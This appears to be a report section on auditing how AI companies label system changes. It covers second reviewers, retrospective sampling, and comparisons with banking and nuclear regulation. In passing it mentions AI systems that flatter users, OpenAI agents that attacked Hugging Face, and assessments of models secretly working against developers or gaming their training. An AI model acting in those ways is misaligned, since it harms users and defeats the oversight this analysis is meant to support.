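Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of substantive changes and wrongly escalate 10% of cosmetic ones. If either can require full review, a substantive change avoids it only if both reviewers miss the change. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of substantive changes.

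Two people in the same company are unlikely to make independent errors. If m is the rate at which each misses substantive changes and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

probability that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The two reviewers' mistakes are independent at a correlation of zero and always fall on the same changes at a correlation of one. At 0.5, the chance that both get a change wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of what the first one missed, instead of the 80% expected if their mistakes were independent.

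The company could instead require full review only if both people ask for it, or let a third person settle disagreements. The table assumes that the third person makes errors at the same rates as the others and independently of them:

| Rule | Substantive changes missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation 0.5 | Cosmetic changes sent to full review, independent errors | Sent to full review, correlation 0.5 |
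|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Either can require full review | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree to require it | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |
| A third person decides | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

A rule that both reviewers must agree before a change is classified as substantive misses more substantive changes than a single reviewer would, though it may sound rigorous. The rule gives a team that dislikes full review a second chance to avoid it. A company could adopt such a rule without noticing, for example by letting teams appeal "substantive" labels but not "cosmetic" ones.

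The choice between the other two rules depends on how much a missed substantive change costs relative to a full review. At the invented figures used earlier, $5 million and $50,000, a company that makes 1,000 changes a year, ten of them substantive, would bear about $15.4 million a year in reviews and losses with one reviewer. If errors are independent, letting either of two people escalate lowers this to $11.9 million, and using a third person instead lowers it to $7.0 million. The either-person rule misses fewer changes but sends 188 cosmetic changes a year to full review, compared with 28 under the third-person rule. It is cheaper only if a missed change costs more than about 250 times as much as a review.

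The figure for the third person is probably too optimistic, because the changes two people disagree on tend to be difficult. If the third person did no better than chance on them, the company would have the same error rates as with a single reviewer. At these prices, the third-person rule beats the either-person rule only if the third person is wrong in fewer than about 36% of disputes.

### Double reading of mammograms

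The same two errors occur in breast screening. A radiologist reading a mammogram can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman for further tests. Cancer is also rare among the women screened, at fewer than one in a hundred in England. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan.

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled 17 comparisons of double and single reading in a 2008 meta-analysis. Double reading found more cancers but also led to more recalls. When the programme used arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, the odds of finding a cancer were 2% to 15% higher than with one reader, and the odds of a recall were 4% to 8% lower.

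The gain in detection is consistent with the table, where a third person raises the share of substantive changes caught from 80% to about 90%. But unnecessary reviews fall from 10% to 2.8% in the table, a far larger drop than the one in recalls. One likely reason is that the same harmless shadow worries both radiologists, so their false alarms are strongly correlated. Two engineers reading an alarming but harmless edit would probably also tend to make the same mistake.

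In 2022, Jennifer Cooper and colleagues studied how seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader, using records of about 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres. Some centres hid the first decision from the second reader and others didn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too if the decision was visible. Such agreement is a problem because it bypasses arbitration. Hiding the decision was associated with about 8% lower odds of recall and no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded and 20.6% where she was not.

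These differences are small, and the centres that hid the decision may have differed in other ways. In screening, the second reader copied the cautious label. In an AI company most first labels will be "cosmetic", so copying would more often let a substantive change through. Radiologists also learn about some of their misses when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. A company that wants comparable error rates for its reviewers has to create that feedback itself.

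### How the EU handles changes to bank models

European banks have classified changes to their models under a detailed law for more than a decade. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted exposures, which are its loans and other claims adjusted for risk. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may calculate some of these risks with its own models. This gives it a financial reason to prefer a model that makes its loans look safer, because it will need less capital.

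The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three categories:

| Category | Numerical threshold | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Risk-weighted exposures for credit fall by 1.5% across the bank, or by 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get permission first |
| Not material, advance notice | Risk-weighted exposures fall by 5% or more for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
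| Not material, later notice | None of these | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The annexes also list certain kinds of change that fall into one of the first two categories regardless of their numerical effect. The thresholds count only decreases, because a bank would not try to slip through a change that raises its capital requirement. The bank measures the effect by comparing its exposures before and after the change, using the same loans at the same date. An AI company has no comparable single figure for safety.

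Two further rules address problems that AI companies also face. A bank must not split one material change into several smaller ones, and when in doubt it must choose the highest category that might apply. For example, if a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposures and a model covers €20 billion of them, a change that removes €3.2 billion is material because it lowers the model's total by 16% and the bank's by 1.6%. If the bank could split it into four changes of €0.8 billion, each would lower the model's total by less than 5%, and the supervisor might hear of them only afterwards.

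Under this law, supervisors review the labels as well as the changes themselves. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that the two months' notice gives them time to challenge the classification and reclassify a change as material. But they get no such chance with a change that the bank has put in the lowest category, because the bank has already made it. The regulation also requires a bank to submit a report from its independent reviewers only when it asks for permission, which it does for changes it has already labelled material. The changes most likely to be misclassified can therefore reach supervisors without that report.

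The EBA's draft would close part of this gap by clarifying that a bank's internal validation staff should assess the classification. It also spells out what counts as splitting. If a bank changes how it treats money recovered from collateral, and applies the new method first to some kinds of collateral and then to others, it must add up the effects. Changes that take longer than a year to introduce are exempt if the bank notifies its supervisor of the plan.

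In other respects the draft is more lenient. The EBA found that the number of material changes had strained supervisors and caused "undue delays", which kept banks from improving their models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves. The draft therefore moves many changes out of the material category unless they breach a numerical threshold. Fundamental redesigns, such as a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, would still need permission whatever their effect. The Commission must endorse the draft before it can become law.

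Publicly lowering the standard, with reasons, is very different from classification drift. The draft also counts changes to the checking process as changes. A bank must notify the supervisor before making its validation tests unequivocally more lenient, but it can report stricter tests afterwards. An AI company could copy this rule for its own classification policy. Oddly, the EBA would let banks wait until afterwards to report changes to their policies on classifying changes, so a supervisor might learn late that a bank had started using the word "material" more narrowly.

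### OpenAI's internal groups

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of the powers of an arbitrator, because it decides doubtful cases about what the company's framework for severe risks covers. Its decisions can affect releases, because *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability to have adequate safeguards before release. But OpenAI has not described any routine in which the group reviews changes that engineers have already called minor.

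None of the three rules accounts for the leadership's power to reject the group's recommendations. When a company can overrule its second reviewer, her review prevents fewer errors than the table suggests. If managers set aside half of her objections, two otherwise independent reviewers would miss 12% of substantive changes instead of 4%, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. OpenAI overruled its expert testers when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

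A separate body, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has used stronger powers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants tighter oversight of OpenAI, committee member Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. The group notes that little is known about when or why the committee intervened. These interventions concerned model releases, and Kolter's testimony doesn't show that the committee checks how staff label smaller changes.

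### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators could "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed" and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That role is broad enough to include reviewing how changes are classified, though the announcement doesn't mention it.

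Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would directly fund the work of the reviewer, the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work.

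In October Anthropic went further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

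UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is weaker on one point, since a bank supervisor can reclassify a change and make the bank wait, while METR's published powers are to investigate and report.

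OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks in detail:

| Assessor | Subject of the first assessment | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months |
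| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, by examining the inside of models | Not stated |

None of these assignments includes checking labels on changes to deployed systems. thezvi also objects that none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. The closest assignment is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which is to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

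Assessors also have narrower access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is useful to readers of its findings but gives Apollo no say over how a change is labelled.

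Reviewers would need a list of every change and a rule that kept a disputed change from going live until someone had resolved the dispute, and these are bigger obstacles than staffing. If a second opinion took an hour, 1,000 a year would take about 125 working days, or roughly half of one person's time. METR's six people at Anthropic could in principle manage that alongside other work.

### Rubber-stamping and shared assumptions

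A second reviewer may approve almost everything, particularly if she has a long queue and nearly every change in it is cosmetic. If she can see the first label and half the time copies it without reading the edit, the two people together miss 12% of substantive changes under the either-person rule, even if her errors are otherwise independent.

The first reviewer may also take less care when someone else will check the work. If each reviewer relied on the other and their separate miss rates rose from 20% to 45%, together they would miss about 20%, no better than one careful reviewer.

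Records of disagreements can reveal both problems. With independent errors at the assumed rates, two reviewers would label about 181 of 1,000 changes differently. If they disagreed on only ten, they might both be far more accurate than assumed, or one might be copying the other. The reviewer's labels for the old changes mixed into her queue can show which explanation is right. If she calls 18 of 20 known substantive changes cosmetic, her agreement with the engineer is very weak evidence that the engineer's labels are correct.

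Shared assumptions are harder to detect because both people may be working carefully. Two engineers trained at the same company could each read xAI's instruction to Grok to "reflect the tone of the post" as advice about style, as its wording suggests. Hiding the first engineer's label from the second doesn't help if both would have chosen it anyway.

A second reviewer is more useful if she gathers different evidence from the first. Because GPT-4o's testers had spent time talking to the model, they noticed something the automated evaluations missed. A company could choose a second reviewer from security or customer support and let her run one test of her choice before she decides. She might make more errors than a second engineer would and still catch more of the first engineer's misses. If the first engineer misses 20% of substantive changes, a reviewer who misses 30% but errs independently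 brings the combined miss rate to 6%. A second engineer who also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first engineer's, brings it to 12%.

### AI models as second reviewers

An AI model is an attractive second reviewer because it could read every edit within minutes. But it may come from the same family as the system under review, with similar training data and methods. For example, if a new version of a chatbot is too agreeable, an earlier version that judges its answers may not flag the problem.

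Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise the training records of its successor, Opus 4.8, and to score some of its alignment tests. The company acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and checked whether it favoured work labelled as Claude's. That check can detect favouritism but not mistakes that both models make. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests, but on fewer scenarios.

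Running more copies of the same model won't correct the errors they share. Say a model misses 20% of substantive changes, half of those misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, and the rest occur at random. Two copies would together miss about 11%, and a hundred copies would still miss 10%. Two reviewers that each miss 20% but make independent errors would together miss 4%.

Models from the same family can still find real problems. Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, a nearly final draft of the Opus 4.8 report and internal discussions about it. The model found the draft mostly accurate but pointed out, among other things, that no test covered a model's attempts to game its own training. A person might have noticed this gap too, but the example suggests that an AI reviewer can contribute when it sees more than a summary.

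Human investigators also use AI to review large amounts of material. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

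For classifying changes, this favours using an AI model only to add reviews. The model could escalate a change that both people had called cosmetic, but could not overrule a person who wanted full review. A model from a different developer would probably share fewer blind spots. The company could measure this by testing the model on the same known cases it uses to test people.

### Delay

Getting a second opinion always delays a change, even when the review takes only an hour. If the reviewer works through her queue once a day, a prompt edit that used to go live in the afternoon will go live the next day. This delay is tolerable for most edits, but not for urgent repairs.

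For urgent changes, the company could let one person release the change and require a second opinion within 24 hours. It would have to define "urgent" narrowly and count how often teams use the exception, or they would start using it routinely. The second reviewer would also need the power to have the change reversed. Because the change would already be in use, her review would be closer to a check after release than to a second opinion.

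The larger delay comes from the full reviews that second opinions trigger. In the example of 1,000 changes, moving from one reviewer to the either-person rule adds 89 unnecessary full reviews a year. At 20 person-days each, these take about 1,780 person-days, compared with 125 for the second opinions themselves. The EBA's experience shows that sending too many changes to the more demanding route can overload reviewers, delay useful improvements and put the organisation under pressure to narrow its definition of a material change.

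## Retrospective sampling of changes labelled cosmetic

In retrospective sampling, the company takes a sample of changes that received only a light review and gives each one the full review it skipped. Because this happens after release, reviewers can use evidence that wasn't available for a second opinion beforehand. The review comes too late for the first users of a harmful change, but it can show how often cosmetic labels are wrong. Complaints and ordinary full reviews can't show this, because both leave out errors that nobody noticed.

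### The procedure

A company could organise the work in six steps:

1. The release system logs every change automatically, with the exact edit, the label, the reason for the label and the time of release.
2. The company keeps a snapshot of the system from just before and just after each change, including the system prompt, filters, routing settings and serving code as well as the weights.
3. Someone outside the teams that made the changes draws a random sample once the labels are final.
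4. Reviewers put the sampled changes through full review, comparing the two snapshots.
5. The company uses the results to estimate how many changes it mislabelled in total.
6. It relabels the changes that proved substantive, repairs the live system and adjusts the rule that led to the wrong label.

Logging has to be automatic because a change missing from the log cannot be sampled. A log that recorded only deliberate prompt edits would have missed xAI's July 2025 code update, which accidentally restored old instructions.

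Old versions of a system usually take little extra space to store. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but most changes leave the weights alone, so the company can store one copy of the weights and keep each prompt or filter edit as a small file. Parts that the company doesn't control are harder to preserve. A search tool returns different pages six months later, and a supplier may have withdrawn the model behind its API. Reviewers can then test only an approximation of the system that users had.

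Undoing a faulty edit may break something else if engineers have made fifty more edits since, so the repair is a new change that needs its own label. The company should also look for later changes that engineers labelled cosmetic by analogy with the faulty one.

### How much a sample of 60 can find

In the earlier example, a company made 400 changes in a quarter and labelled 380 of them cosmetic, about five wrongly. Assume for now that a re-review never makes a mistake, and that the company re-reviews 60 of the 380, chosen at random. The sample misses all five errors only if each of them is among the 320 changes left out:

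(320/380) × (319/379) × (318/378) × (317/377) × (316/376) ≈ 0.42

The company therefore has a 58% chance of finding at least one error. If it instead samples 60 of the 80 doubtful changes, which contain about three of the five errors, the chance rises to 99%.

The targeted sample takes the same effort and finds more errors, but it provides no information about the other 300 changes. It also depends on someone having recognised which changes were doubtful, and a team that knew where the auditors looked could describe more of its work as routine. A company could instead sample 50 changes from the doubtful group and ten from the rest, then weight the results. Each error in the doubtful group would count as 1.6 errors (80 divided by 50), and each error among the routine changes would count as 30 (300 divided by ten). Two errors among the 50 and none among the ten would give an estimate of 3.2.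 A single error among the ten would add 30 to the estimate. One case is too little evidence to support that increase, but it is a good reason to sample more routine changes.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accurate labelling than it may seem. If 60 changes are chosen at random from the 380 labelled cosmetic and all are labelled correctly, there could still be up to about 17 errors among the 380 (4.5%) at 95% confidence. If the company repeats this every quarter and finds no errors for a year, the upper limit is again about 17 errors, but among 1,520 changes, or about 1.1%.

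The number of changes in a sample matters more than their share of the total. EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, guidance from a group of contractors that run US government nuclear sites, applies this to past decisions about whether a change raises a new safety question. It accepts sampling a smaller percentage of decisions at a site that makes 200 a year than at a site that makes only a few of one type. If a tenth of the decisions are wrong, a reviewer must check 27 out of 200, but 16 out of 20, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

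Samples of this size are poor at detecting drift. When the team in the example stopped sending the 80 doubtful changes to full review, the error rate among its cosmetic labels rose from 0.5% to about 1.2%. To detect that rise reliably with random samples, the company would need to re-review about 2,500 changes from before the rise and 2,500 from after it. At 240 re-reviews a year, each set would take about ten years to collect. Giving today's reviewers old cases with known results is a much faster way to check whether their standard has slipped.

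Sampling is also expensive. At $50,000 each, 60 re-reviews cost $3 million a quarter. For $1 million more, the company could fully review all 80 doubtful changes before release, and it should do that instead if it knows their true risk. But a company doesn't know at first that 4% of these changes are substantive. It might run a large sample once to measure the risk of each kind of change, revise its rules, and then keep a smaller sample going to check that the rules still work.

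### Errors in the re-review

Full review missed the problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a re-review using the same tests would probably have missed it too. If re-reviews catch only half of the substantive changes they examine, the random sample's chance of finding an error falls from 58% to 34%, and the targeted sample's falls from 99% to 76%. A random sample in which no errors were found would then be consistent with about 35 errors among the 380 changes, rather than 17.

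Re-reviews can also raise false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of cosmetic changes and catch half of the substantive ones, about three in four of the changes they flag will be harmless. A company that knows both rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If reviewers flagged 2.6% of a very large sample, the corrected error rate would be 0.6 ÷ 48, or about 1.25%. In a sample of 60, however, one more flagged change raises the corrected estimate by 3.5 percentage points, nearly three times the true rate. The company would do better to have a different group repeat the tests on every flagged change before counting it as an error. To measure the detection rate, the company can slip known substantive changes into the sample, as it would to test a second reviewer.

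### Nuclear inspectors' samples

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long sampled the decisions that plant owners make under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule for changes at American nuclear plants. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2016) describes one such check. A plant's staff wanted to install a device to let flood water out, and they decided after screening the change that it did not need a full evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the screening records and agreed.

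The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives five years of results from these inspections:

| Year | Samples | Findings | Findings per 100 samples | Inspection hours per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

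All of the findings were at the lowest level of significance. A finding can concern an incomplete record as well as a missing evaluation, so the number of findings is not the number of wrong labels.

At the end of 2016 the NRC cut the time for this inspection from two weeks to one, and findings fell further than the number of samples did. Regional representatives blamed the lack of time, which is plausible, but the NRC also moved permanent plant modifications to another inspection at the same time, so the 2017 samples covered different work. The rate of findings per sample had also been almost as low in 2014, under the longer inspection.

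Results also varied by region. In 2013, inspectors recorded findings in 0.3% of samples in one of the NRC's four regions and in 5.8% in another. Differences between plants, between inspectors, or both may explain the gap. NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that the guidance did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase in risk. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant. If experts disagree this much about the threshold, the error rate found in a re-review depends partly on who does the reviewing.

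The inspections have also become less frequent and less specific. Under the NRC (2006) procedure, inspectors at a plant with one reactor had to examine at least five full evaluations and ten changes that the owner had kept out of full evaluation. Most of the effort therefore went to the group where misclassified changes would be. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required only seven evaluations or screenings at each site every four years. Inspectors checked whether the owner had been right to require or skip an evaluation, but they chose complex and risky changes, so their results could not be generalized to the rest. A single reactor generates about 1,900 screenings in four years, so even if all seven were screenings, inspectors had to look at only about one in 270.

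Since July 2026 there has been no minimum for this kind of check. The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) covers a site's engineering in 175 to 210 hours and lists 50.59 decisions among many subjects an inspector may choose. Three of its five example plans set aside five hours for a screening or evaluation, and the other two set aside none. Inspectors can still request a list of every screening from the past four years and could draw a random sample from it. Under a separate procedure, the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors examine two modifications per site each year, but they check whether the modification harmed the equipment, not whether the owner chose the right route.

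NRC staff wanted the new engineering inspection to take place every year. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, reports that the agency's commissioners chose every three years, which cuts the average effort from 175 hours a year to about 58. The case for less inspection is that plants have become safer. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns are about half as common as in the early 2000s.

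These are good measures because they don't depend on how thoroughly inspectors look. The staff gave less weight to minor inspection findings, which had risen and fallen with changes in how inspectors applied the threshold. But they also identified procedures that had produced few findings as candidates for cuts. An AI company that used the same reasoning to shorten re-reviews of its own samples would have to be careful, since a shorter re-review finds fewer errors even if just as many exist. It would also lack an equivalent of the shutdown count, which measures safety independently of any audit.

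### Comparing the live system with the baseline

Reviewers who sample changes examine them one at a time, so they can approve every step of a decline. In the earlier example of ten updates that each lowered the refusal rate slightly, the first drop on a test of 500 prompts is about one and a half times the standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. After all ten updates, the total drop from the baseline on the same prompts is more than eight standard errors.

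The company should also put the live system through full review at regular intervals, whatever labels the changes received, and compare it with the baseline. One review costs about $50,000 and covers the combined effect of a quarter's changes, including any harmful interactions between them. Testers should use the same interface as customers, because faults like Anthropic's routing error in 2025 don't appear in a test of the weights alone. They should also rerun the tests on the stored baseline, because test questions and automated judges change over time and old scores may not be comparable with new ones.

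If the comparison reveals a problem, engineers can use the snapshots to find its cause. They test the version from the middle of the quarter to learn which half contains the responsible change, then the middle of that half, and so on. With 400 changes this takes about nine tests, and each needs to repeat only the evaluation that failed. The method works well if a single change caused the problem and its effect lasted. If two changes caused it together, engineers will find only the later one, which may be harmless by itself.

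The baseline is normally the last version that went through full review, so every quarterly comparison could produce a new baseline. A system that became slightly worse each quarter might then pass every comparison and still decline a great deal over several years. To prevent this, the company can keep an older snapshot as a second reference or set a minimum score for all versions.

A comparison with the baseline can't replace sampling, because it doesn't produce an error rate for the labels. It misses a harmful change that engineers released and withdrew between two comparisons, and it can miss two changes whose effects cancel out. It also covers only the system the company runs. In Schnurr's example of a hospital with four systems, one vendor's update disrupted the alarms of another vendor's system. Each vendor could compare its own product with its baseline and find nothing wrong, and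 only the hospital could test all four systems together.

### Penalties and honest records

The prospect of an audit may also change how teams label in the first place. Suppose a team knows that a change is substantive, but a cosmetic label would save it a $50,000 review. Leaving aside the team's share of any later damage, an audit deters it only if

penalty × probability of an audit > $50,000

If the company samples 60 of 380 changes, each has a 16% chance of being re-reviewed, and the penalty must exceed about $317,000. If it samples 60 of the 80 doubtful changes, the chance for each of those rises to 75%, and a penalty of about $67,000 is enough. Both penalties double if the re-review catches only half of the substantive changes it examines. At the old NRC minimum of about one screening in 270, the penalty would have to exceed $13 million.

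But most of the trouble in the 400-change example came from teams that didn't know whether their changes were substantive. Each doubtful change had a 4% chance of being substantive, so an auditor would usually find nothing to punish when a team skipped the review. Under the earlier assumptions, the team saves $50,000 by skipping it and takes on an expected $20,000 of later damage. To offset the remaining $30,000, the penalty would have to be $1 million even with the 75% audit rate, and $4.75 million with random sampling. A company could hardly impose a penalty that large on engineers for an honest mistake.

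Large penalties would also spoil the records that sampling depends on. An engineer who writes "might affect refusals, not tested" on a change form gives an auditor a good reason to look at that change. If the same note could later cost her a bonus, she will learn to write "routine edit" instead, and the company's log would no longer show which changes were doubtful. Congressional investigators were able to establish why Boeing avoided calling MCAS new only because employees had written down their reasons.

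Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report their own mistakes. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. In hospitals, Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that nursing units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A rise in recorded errors can therefore be a good sign, and a company that punished teams for their error rates would probably lower the recorded rates without reducing the number of errors.

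A workable compromise is to penalise people for releasing unlogged changes, leaving out known test results or splitting a change to avoid review, but not for honest misjudgements. The company can respond to those by changing the rule. If too many sampled prompt edits of some kind turn out to be substantive, all edits of that kind could go to full review for the next quarter. Reviewing the 80 doubtful changes this way would cost the team $4 million. That would give the team a strong reason to label carefully, but also some reason to hope that auditors find nothing.

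### Which laws would reach the label

Few laws on AI provide for anything like the NRC's samples. Article 80 of the EU AI Act comes closest, though it concerns systems labelled not high-risk rather than changes labelled cosmetic. It lets a national market surveillance authority evaluate such a system if the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider's classification is wrong. The authority can then require the provider to bring the system into compliance. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to get around the Act's requirements.

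If an update turns a tool that sorted CVs by date into one that ranks applicants, an authority could use Article 80 to challenge the vendor's claim that the tool is still not high-risk. But Article 80 doesn't apply if the vendor already accepts that its system is high-risk and calls an update insubstantial. The authority would then have to rely on its general powers to investigate whether products comply. Article 80 also requires a reason for suspicion, so it doesn't provide for the random checks that would find errors nobody suspects.

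Audits of frontier AI developers under Illinois Senate Bill 315 are due to begin in 2028. Whether they cover how a company labels changes will depend on the standard auditors apply. If that standard is the company's own published safety policy, auditors can check labels only to the extent that the policy explains how staff should choose them. A policy that promised to log every change and re-review a random sample would give auditors far more to check than one that promised only to reassess "significant" changes.

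Of the three, only the NRC's inspections directly target the decision to use the light route for a change, and they are no longer required to cover any such decisions.

### What outsiders can check

Someone without access to a company's log can't sample its labels, but can ask whether the system on offer is still the one that the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall looked for ways to confirm this at nine companies that sell access to their own models:

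| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety results for a named, fixed version that customers can call | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the version in use is the one evaluated | 0 |
| Terms of service that allow independent benchmarking | 3 |

Anthropic is the partial exception because it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores but refers to the models by family names such as "gpt-5-main". Customers can call a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not link it to any of those names.

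No provider offered a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a dated model name match those evaluated. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using, so most of the public has even less information than API customers.

One person scored all nine providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers independently. Abraham and Bucknall did look hard for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero.

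Outsiders can also detect changes from a system's behaviour. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. Outside testers have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare this week's answers with last month's.

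Some services also report the probability that the model assigned to each token. Timothée Chauvin and colleagues found that tracking these probabilities for a single token of output was cheap enough to repeat often and sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning. A test this sensitive will also flag many harmless changes. It may still miss an edit to a filter that acts only on rare requests if none of the test prompts triggers the filter.

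Companies can restrict this work by contract. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking, even though it ranked second among the nine companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard. Five others forbid using their services to build competing products, in wording that might also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

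Outside tests would be most useful when combined with the company's own log. If an outside monitor detects a change in a model on a day with no log entry, an auditor with access to both knows that the log is incomplete. Sampling from the log cannot find such unlogged changes.

### Late discovery, hindsight and rare disasters

Every error that sampling finds has already reached users. If the company draws its sample at the end of each quarter, a misclassified change will have been live for about six and a half weeks on average before re-review starts. Drawing four or five changes a week instead would take the same amount of work and cut the average wait to a few days.

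Once reviewers know that a change caused harm, they may also judge the original label unfairly. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney reported an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists assessed the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points.

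A company can reduce this effect by using two groups of reviewers. One runs the tests and decides whether the change was substantive. The other sees only the information the engineer had at the time, mixed with similar files on harmless changes, and labels each file. If most of the second group also choose "cosmetic", the problem is the rule or the available evidence, and blaming the engineer would achieve nothing.

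Rare, severe errors are the hardest to catch this way. If one in every 2,000 changes labelled cosmetic could lead to a disaster, the company in the example would release about three such changes every four years. A random sample of 60 in 380 has a 16% chance of including any given one, so on average the company would release six over more than eight years before a sample caught one.

Retrospective sampling at any practical rate is too slow for changes that could cause severe harm. A company could list the kinds of edit most likely to cause it, such as changes to the filters that block help with biological weapons, and fully review every edit of those kinds before release, though no such list would be complete.
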